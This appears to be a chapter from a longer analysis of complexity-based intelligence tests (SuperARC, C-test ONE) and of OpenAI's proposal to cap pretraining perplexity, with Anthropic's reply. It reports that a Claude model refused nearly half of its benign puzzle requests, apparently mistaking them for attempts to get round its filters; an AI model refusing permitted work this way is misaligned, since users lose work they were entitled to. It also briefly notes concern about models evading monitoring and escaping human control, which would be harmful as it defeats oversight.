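For the main test, the researchers gave each language model 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the correct formulas into three types. A copy simply prints the sequence, and an ordinal formula lists the positions of the 1s. Everything else counts as a real attempt to capture the pattern. The score is

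φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers that are correct and neither copies nor ordinal formulas, ρ₂ is the share of correct ordinal formulas, and ρ₃ is the share of correct copies. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the formulas become simpler relative to the sequences, according to the block method. A copy is about as complex as the sequence itself, which gives a δ of 0.76, so a model that copied everything would score 0.0076.

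| Model | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 100%, all ordinal | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81%, all ordinal | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 20%, including 6% of the best type | 0.033 |
| Gemini (an early version) | 100%, all copies | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 language models got every sequence wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have often become worse at finding the rule behind a sequence while getting better at benchmarks built around human questions.

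That may be right, but it is strange that models able to write software failed on all 100 short sequences when printing the digits would have counted as correct. We can't tell from the score of zero why they failed. The newer models may have tried and failed to find a real formula each time, whereas the older ones settled for copying, or there may have been a problem with the prompts or the checking.

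Copying is the best answer for some of the sequences, because the researchers deliberately included random ones, and most random sequences have no program much shorter than themselves. A model that correctly found no pattern and printed the digits would get about a hundredth of the credit given for a real formula.

The top row of the published results lists AIXI together with the researchers' own two methods, the Coding Theorem and block methods, with a perfect score of 1.000. Nobody can run AIXI, so it wasn't tested. The researchers say their own methods would score perfectly by design, since the test uses them to measure complexity. They treat all three as examples of artificial superintelligence.

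If a risk argument used "superintelligent" in this sense, a table of what small Turing machines print would already be superintelligent, and it would be no danger to anyone. The 2011 comparison of people with Q-learning had the same problem. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues would reject this reading of the risk argument, since they say a system could excel at SuperARC and still lack social intelligence, common sense and goal-directed behaviour. But the singularity claim depends on those abilities, because a machine would need them to escape human control.

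### Hernández-Orallo's objections

Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't rule out rival continuations. SuperARC also treats the knowledge people share as contamination and removes it by using strings of 0s and 1s. Under those conditions, it is unsurprising that models mostly print the sequence.

The SuperARC paper came out before these objections, but parts of it bear on them. It uses binary sequences because models did much better on integer sequences, apparently by matching familiar ones to formulas they had memorised. To test whether the choice of sequences mattered, it recalculates the scores on random samples from the 100, and they change little. It also says that anyone can easily generate new sequences. This answers part of the complaint about a fixed stock, though samples from the same 100 sequences can't show how models would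 score on other kinds.

The objection about rival continuations applies less to the main test, in which a model only has to reproduce the digits it was shown, so two formulas that continue differently can both be correct. The objection is stronger for another of the group's experiments, in which forecasting models had to predict the last digit of a sequence. Lag-Llama got 70% right on sequences with a recursive pattern, while two other models got barely 50%. On random sequences, where no continuation is better supported than another, all of them were close to guessing.

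The main test therefore avoids the problem, but a good score on it isn't direct evidence of an ability to predict. A formula that is correct for the digits shown may predict any digits afterwards.

### Using a language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's test, C-test ONE, appeared in October 2026. It reuses the 1998 design but replaces the simple computer with a small language model. The programs are prompts in ordinary English, and the model runs each one by reading it and writing an answer.

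A language model gives a probability to each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, based on the text before it. A prompt's length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the whole prompt. If a prompt has three tokens with probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, its probability is 1/64 and its length is 6 bits. Familiar phrases therefore take fewer bits. Counting tokens would be cruder, because with a vocabulary of about 100,000 each token would count as about 17 bits, whether it was predictable or not.

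With a language model as reference machine, the Kt of a continuation is

Kt = min over prompts p of [cost of p given the terms shown + log₂ τ(p)]

where τ(p) is the number of tokens the model uses before it has given the right continuation, including its reasoning. If the model can continue the sequence without any help, the prompt is empty and costs nothing, and Kt is just the logarithm of the tokens used. Otherwise, the prompt only has to supply whatever the terms don't already make clear.

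This lets the test include knowledge. A program that outputs the kings and queens of England has to contain the whole list on a simple computer, but needs only a few common words on a language model. Hernández-Orallo presents using a language model as a way to base the reference machine on human culture, but acknowledges that the test then leans towards English and Western culture. Critics such as Sterkenburg think that a reference machine is a hidden set of inductive biases, and this choice at least makes the biases visible.

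C-test ONE also keeps the requirement that there be no rival answers, which Hernández-Orallo calls unquestionability. Any rule that fits the terms shown but continues them differently must take more bits than the correct rule with the fewest bits, plus a margin. The margin is the fewest bits an exception clause, such as "except …", can take, because adding one would otherwise turn any rule into a rival. It is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B, the main reference model.

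A competing rule can always list the terms shown and then add anything. Showing more terms makes this rule more complex, while the complexity of the real rule stays the same. With enough terms, the real rule is the simpler one, provided that it compresses the sequence, which no rule can do for a random sequence.

To produce and grade the questions, the test works like this:

1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, invents a rule about a theme, such as chess openings, and writes out the sequence.
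2. Separate runs of the same model follow the rule without seeing the first answer. If they reproduce the sequence, the item is valid.
3. Gemini writes shorter versions of the rule and also a set of rivals. The reference model prices them all, and the test shows more terms until no rival is within the margin.
4. The reference model tries to continue the sequence with various hints, then with the full rule. If one of these prompts works, the item is certified, and the cheapest one found determines its Kt.
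5. Each model under test sees the terms three times and gives the next five. All five must be right.

### One question in detail

One certified item starts with "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday", alternating between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The tested models receive the first thirteen terms, which include all three star ratings, four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter) and the days from Monday to Thursday, and end on a second "2 stars". The next five terms are umami, friday, 3 stars, sweet and saturday.

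The shortest version of the full rule is 131.5 bits long for Qwen3-14B, so any rival rule must be longer than 152.1 bits. When only five terms were visible, the question was disqualified because a rule that repeated those five forever took only 138.9 bits. With thirteen terms visible, the shortest rival the search found took 165.0 bits.

Qwen3-14B then tried to continue the sequence with different hints.

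| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 5,820 | failed |
| basic tastes | 30.8 | 3,723 | failed |
| 5 basic tastes | 31.6 | 1,184 | correct |
| The 5 basic tastes | 39.5 | 3,136 | correct |

Without the number, the model went back to "sweet" after the four tastes it was shown. The smallest successful hint is 31.6 bits. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which is 10.2, gives the item a Kt of 41.8 bits.

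The twelve models under test got 14 of 36 attempts right, and their most common wrong answer also went back to "sweet". That answer may be defensible, because many people learned that there are four basic tastes, and all four have just appeared in the sequence. One of Gemini's rivals used this rule, describing the tastes as the four classic Western ones, but its estimated complexity was too high to disqualify the item. A shorter wording might disqualify it. Adding the number 5 to the hint added less than one bit, so adding "four" to the full rule would probably add much less than the margin of 20.6 bits, which would make the item questionable.

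Checks in *Artificiality's First Exam* suggest that asking for more rivals of the same kind would rarely change a verdict. They can't rule out that someone could write the same rival in fewer bits.

### Twelve models and 51 questions

The researcher generated 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Qwen3-14B classed 71 of these as unquestionable and certified 51, and the results come mainly from those 51. The twelve models tested ranged from two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

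Items with a higher Kt were harder for the models. The rank correlation between Kt and the models' success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. A value of −1 would mean that success always fell as Kt rose. The six strongest models got 98% of attempts right on items with a Kt below 50 bits, but 19% on items above 190 bits.

The time term contributed almost nothing, because even 12,000 tokens add only 13.6 bits. Leaving it out gave a correlation of −0.78. Counting the characters in Gemini's original rule gave −0.68, which means that much of the success in predicting difficulty came from harder rules taking longer to state. Still, the measure did better than the character count with all three reference machines, and much better with one.

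Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it gets half its attempts right, and estimates it by fitting a curve to the results. The abilities had a rank correlation of 0.76 with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Only ten of the twelve models are in that index, and the ordinary correlation was 0.87, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97. This agreement is a good sign that the test measures something that other benchmarks also measure. It doesn't show whether they measure the Legg–Hutter score, because nobody can calculate that score for any of these models.

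The hardest items may not match what most people mean by intelligence. One item of 303 bits gives the sequence red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71, blue 81. To get each number, we multiply the position by the snooker ball's point value, square the result, add up its digits, add the position, reverse the digits, and halve the result if it is even. All 36 attempts failed. A machine that found such rules would be impressive, but a rule can have a high Kt because it combines many arbitrary steps. A problem that matters to us may instead need a deep idea that takes few words to state.

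Hernández-Orallo also worries about the opposite case. Someone can specify a cipher and its key in one line, and a computer can easily generate the output, but the terms reveal nothing about how they were produced. Such an item would have a low Kt, yet every model might still fail it. The test contains no such items because the reference model can't compute ciphers internally, but a more capable reference machine might allow them.

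### Changing the reference machine

Language models differ, so the test's results can depend on the choice of reference model, just as the invariance theorem leaves the complexity of short programs dependent on the choice of reference machine. Hernández-Orallo checked how much this matters by grading the items with three reference models: Qwen3-14B, the smaller Qwen3-8B from the same family, and Phi-4-reasoning from a different family.

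An item's estimated complexity can vary greatly between models. One sequence begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, and its rule is to reverse the name of each month, keep the first three letters and add the month's number. Qwen3-14B could continue it with the hint "Month names reversed", so the item gets 50.3 bits. The other two models needed the full rule, so it gets 113.5 bits with Qwen3-8B and 127.7 with Phi-4. The order of two items can also reverse between models. One item gets 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4, while another gets 66 with Qwen3-14B and 8 with Phi-4.

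The ranking of the models under test was much more stable, because it averages over many items. The rank correlations between the three sets of abilities were 0.92 or higher. Here are the difficulties, in bits, at which the fitted accuracy of six of the models falls below one third:

| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283 | 190 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 266 | 182 | 177 |
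| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 244 | 171 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 238 | 165 | 174 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 153 | 105 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 160 | 94 | 125 |

GPT-5.6-sol ranks first by this standard with all three machines, though it leads by only one bit with Phi-4. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks above Claude Fable with both Qwen machines but below it with Phi-4. Claude Haiku ranks above Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B but below it with the other two machines.

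The ranking also depends on the cut-off. With Phi-4, accuracy falls below two thirds at 130 bits for Claude Fable, 128 for Claude Opus and 125 for GPT-5.6-sol, so the model that ranks first at one cut-off ranks third at the other.

A claim such as "GPT-5.6-sol falls below one-third accuracy before 200 bits" is true with only two of the three reference machines. A risk argument would therefore have to specify both the reference machine and the cut-off. The 283-bit figure is also an extrapolation, since the hardest item that Qwen3-8B certified has only 190 bits.

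### Is it a ratio scale?

Hernández-Orallo suggests that the three machines may measure the same thing in different units. On a ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, zero has a fixed meaning and only the unit is arbitrary, so a single factor converts every measurement from one unit to another. Celsius isn't a ratio scale, because its zero is a convention.

There is some evidence that changing the reference machine mostly multiplies the measured abilities by a constant. When Hernández-Orallo plotted abilities measured with one machine against those measured with another, the points lay close to a straight line through zero, with correlations of 0.985 or higher. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. A single conversion factor would solve much of the problem with reference machines, because multiplying every ability by the same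 factor doesn't change their ranking.

But the rankings do reverse, so a single factor can't be exactly right. When we switch from Qwen3-14B to Phi-4, GPT-5.6-sol's ability falls from about 160 bits to about 152, a factor of 0.95, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rises from about 77 to 98, a factor of 1.28. Part of the difference may be chance, since the fits use only 51 and 38 items. The two smallest models also raise the correlations, because their abilities are near zero on every machine. Without them the correlations are between 0.94 and 0.98. Hernández-Orallo describes the exercise as an empirical check, not a proof.

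Even a true ratio scale would need careful handling in a premise about growth. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search that Levin's method would need, so we could describe a rise from 80 to 160 bits as a doubling of difficulty or as a 2⁸⁰-fold (about 10²⁴-fold) increase in search.

### Whose score is it?

The row for Claude Fable 5.1 combines replies from two models. The plain version refused 100 of its 213 requests on the 71 unquestionable items, perhaps because the puzzles resembled attempts to get round its safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version with a fallback, in which another model, recommended by Anthropic, answers any request that Fable refuses. The fallback supplied about two fifths of the replies credited to Fable, and about a tenth of those credited to Claude Opus 5.

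Plain Fable averaged 86% on the questions it answered, against 60% for the version with the fallback. But the plain Claude models refused much more often on hard items, so the 86% comes from an easier set of questions. Treating unanswered questions as missing data instead of failures didn't change the correlation of −0.79, but it leaves Fable's place in the ranking uncertain.

Token budgets raise the same question. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens in 73 of its 213 attempts, and those 73 counted as failures. Hernández-Orallo treats the model and its budget together as the system being tested, which agrees with what we found when we penalized agents for computing time. Anyone making an argument about an AI company's strongest system would have to specify whether the system includes its filters, fallbacks and budget.

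The most ambitious claim in *Artificiality's First Exam* is that a weak model can write and grade questions that much stronger models mostly fail. With Qwen3-14B as the weak model, this "supra-intelligence window" runs from 190 to 380 bits for GPT-5.6-sol, but it contains only ten items. GPT-5.6-sol got 27% of its attempts at them right. It solved two of the ten on a majority of attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 3% to 56% for its success rate by that measure. The window may well start higher for this model. The evidence is firmer for weaker models, whose windows contain 20 or more items.

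### The best description found so far

C-test ONE estimates every Kt by heuristic search. Gemini suggests some prompts, and the reference model runs only a few of those that would give the lowest Kt. If the search misses the best prompt, the published value is too high. It can't be lower than the reference model's own Kt, because any prompt that works sets an upper limit on that Kt.

The item about months shows how this happens. Two other hints, "Months reversed" and "Months spelled backwards", take slightly fewer bits than the winning one and mean almost the same thing, but nobody ran them, so the item's value is probably a few bits too high. Larger errors occur among the hardest items. Two of the ten items above 190 bits had prompts that spelled out ordinary lists, such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest models solved them on 78% and 61% of attempts.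 Further searching lowered the values of both.

Because Kt is computable, we could in principle find its exact value by running every prompt with a lower total in bits than the best one so far. But there may be billions of these even at 41.8 bits, and there could be more than 10⁸⁰ for the snooker item. In practice, we still have only an upper bound, as with K, and no useful way to tell how far below it the true value is.

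*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) avoids this search by defining the complexity differently. Pass lets a language model think, without looking for a helpful hint, and then adds log₂ of the number of thinking tokens to −log₂ of the probability that the model now gives the wanted answer. The measure takes the best stopping point in each run and the median over many runs. If a model typically thinks for 1,024 tokens and then gives the right answer with probability 1/16, the total is 10 + 4 = 14 bits. Getting the right answer would take 16 attempts on average, or 16,384 (2¹⁴) tokens.

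Researchers can estimate this quantity efficiently from the model's own probabilities. It differs from Hernández-Orallo's, however, and the two may rank questions differently even with the same model. For example, a model may need a long or computationally demanding hint to answer a question reliably, yet answer it correctly without a hint one time in sixteen. Both quantities are versions of Levin complexity with a language model as the reference machine, so that description alone doesn't identify which one an argument uses.

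### People haven't taken the test

Neither SuperARC's comparison nor C-test ONE includes scores for people. Zenil's group earlier used its methods to study how well people produce random-looking sequences and found that this ability peaked at age 25, but the task was different. The comparison premise in the singularity claim is about machines and humans, so a table of language model scores can't support it.

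This gap would be easy to fill for C-test ONE, because people could attempt its 51 short questions in a few sittings, whereas a full AIQ test would take a person most of a century. The results would still need careful interpretation, since someone who has never heard of umami would miss one of the easier items, and a person with internet access might do far better than one without.

If people took the test and a machine outscored all of them with every reference model tried, we would have evidence for a specific comparison premise, that the machine is better than any person tested at working out hidden rules from examples. That is more than we had for the Legg–Hutter score. To conclude that we couldn't control the machine, we would also need evidence that this skill goes with the ability to plan and act against resistance, which the test doesn't measure.

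## Text prediction as a computable stand-in

C-test ONE measures a prompt's length by the probability a language model gives it. We can measure any text this way without searching for the best program or hint. Engineers call this measure perplexity. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies use it to help decide how far to develop their systems.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 to the four tokens of a text. Measured in the same way as the prompts in C-test ONE, the tokens take 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, or 7 in total. The model gives the whole text a probability of 1/128, which is 2⁻⁷.

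We can store the text in about that many bits. We can divide the line from 0 to 1 among all possible four-token texts, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Our text gets a stretch 1/128 long, so seven or eight binary digits are enough to specify a point in it. Anyone with the same model can divide the line the same way and recover the text. This method is called arithmetic coding, and Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that for long texts it comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum for a given model.

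The average here is 7/4, or 1.75 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that power, about 3.4, so the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that engineers usually take natural logarithms instead. They call the resulting average, here about 1.21, the log-perplexity or loss, and a lower value means better prediction.

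The code also gives us an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, K. A program that contains the model, a decoder and the 7 bits can print the text, so K is at most that program's length. We have to count the model, because a model that had memorised the text would give every token a probability of 1 and code the text in 0 bits. For four tokens the bound is useless, because a model with eight billion 8-bit parameters adds 64 billion bits, far more than it would take to quote the text. For a trillion tokens at 1.5 bits each, the same model adds only about 4% to the length.

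When AI companies measure how well a model predicts text, they leave out the model's size and test on text the model did not see in training. The result is the length of a code for someone who already has the model, so it isn't a bound on K. But it can be calculated exactly for a given model and text in a single pass.

### Is pretraining a search for short programs?

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Google DeepMind's 2026 report treats it as an approximation of universal compression with limited resources. The ideal is Solomonoff prediction, whose probabilities would give a text a code at most a constant longer than K. Pretraining adjusts a network to make the code for its training text as short as possible, so it pushes towards this ideal as far as the network's size and the available computing power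 allow.

In January 2026, Zenil and colleagues argued the opposite, that language models are lossy statistical compressors and do not estimate Solomonoff induction. A statistical compressor, in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory, gives short codes to frequent patterns, whereas Solomonoff's method gives weight to every process that could have generated the data. A statistical compressor would therefore miss the pattern in the digits of π, as an ordinary file compressor does. A lossy compressor can't reproduce the original exactly, and a network much smaller than its training text can't reproduce all of that text.

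The objection that models are lossy does not affect the code length. The 7 bits in our example encode exactly what the model failed to predict, so the model and the code together reproduce the text without error. The objection that networks learn only frequent patterns matters more. If it is correct, their loss may stop falling well above the level the ideal would reach, and a low loss would be weak evidence that a system can find the rule behind its data.

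Perplexity can also understate that ability. When we measure perplexity, a network gets a fixed amount of computation per token, which isn't enough to work out the millionth digit of π, but a good model could write a program that does. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of compression by code generation.

Neither side can settle the matter by measuring how far a system is from Solomonoff prediction. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable reference machine and search limits, and this objection also applies to the DeepMind view.

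### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held back from training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

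Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who thinks a measure rooted in perplexity could give companies "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under this proposal, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

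Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

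Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss misses what models learn after pretraining, companies could manipulate it, and a limit on pretraining might make companies rely more on riskier methods.

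We should judge perplexity as a measure in its own right, not as an estimate of the Legg–Hutter score. A model's loss on a text gives us neither the score's weights for environments nor the rewards an agent would earn in them.

### How fast is the loss falling?

Perplexity provides unusually direct evidence for a growth premise. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

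But the premise would then be about prediction, and it could be true when the corresponding premise about ability is false. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's systems improved a great deal in that time, almost entirely through later stages of training. Someone who judged progress by perplexity would have concluded that there was very little.

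The loss also has a floor, since no ordinary text is perfectly predictable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among four challenges that Pachocki acknowledges. By Chaitin's result, we can't in general prove that a text has no regularity left to find. We therefore know exactly how far the loss has fallen, but not how much further it can fall.

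### Which text, and which tokens?

Perplexity depends on the text we choose, much as K depends on the reference machine. Suppose model A codes a sample of software in 1,000 bits and a sample of novels in 3,000, while model B needs 1,200 bits for the software and 2,000 for the novels. A is better on the software, but B is better on the novels and on the two samples combined.

If two models give different probabilities, each predicts some text better than the other, so their ranking can reverse with the choice of text. Each model's probabilities for all texts of a given length add up to 1, so if A gives some text a higher probability than B does, B must give some other text a higher probability than A does. No invariance theorem limits the difference. Ivanov notes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any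 text containing one, however capable it is otherwise.

In practice, the choice of text may matter less than this suggests. Ivanov measured 19 models with downloadable weights on three mixtures of text, one each of code, web pages and other material. The results correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture hardly changed Ivanov's main finding. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's curve, which a critic had questioned because recent models train more heavily on code, the kind of text OpenAI tested. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, though, and Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code rather than assume that a result on one would carry over to the others.

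Dividing by the number of tokens also makes perplexity depend on how a model splits the text. Suppose a second model splits our four-token text into seven tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. It also needs 7 bits for the whole text, but its perplexity is 2 instead of 3.4. Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make them look much closer to any fixed limit. Counting bits per character would solve this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

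The text is harder to standardise. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan warns that we can't compare the figures across companies. If everyone used the same public text, it might end up in the training data and models would partly memorise it. Ivanov avoided this by using text written after all the models had finished training. But later models may have trained on that text, so a later comparison needs a new one. Comparing models trained years apart would require either different texts or one text kept secret throughout.

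### Prediction without action

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text, and perplexity measures the model at this stage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good results on tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Anthropic has an internal index of general capability, on which a higher number is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists some of the index's scores alongside OpenAI's losses.

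| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher on this capability index. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much of AI progress happens at a fixed perplexity. Among the 19 models, scores on the Epoch index rose by about 6.9 points a year when perplexity stayed the same. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the gain did not need better pretraining. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

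According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan also argues that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A company that honestly kept to the limit would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways people didn't intend. Kaplan therefore wants companies to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues similarly conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good as part of a larger scheme but is weaker than other proposals.

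These objections concern policy, but they apply equally to the standard argument about AI risk. If "intelligence" meant low loss on a specified text in every premise, we could check claims about it exactly. But a system that only assigns probabilities to tokens takes no actions by itself. The premise that humans could not control it depends on facts about the agent that a company builds from it, including its later training, its tools and the computing power it can use. Two agents built on the same predictor can differ greatly.

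### Where people fall on the scale

OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people, so we would also need to know how well people predict text. Shannon measured this in 1951 by having people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Researchers could repeat the experiment on whatever text the companies agreed on. But language models have read far more than any person could, and have probably predicted text better than people for years. By this measure, the comparison premise would be true, and was presumably true of models that people had no trouble controlling.

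To say anything about danger, we would need to know which abilities come with which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted this for OpenAI's scale. So far researchers have learned it by training a model, measuring its loss and then testing its abilities.
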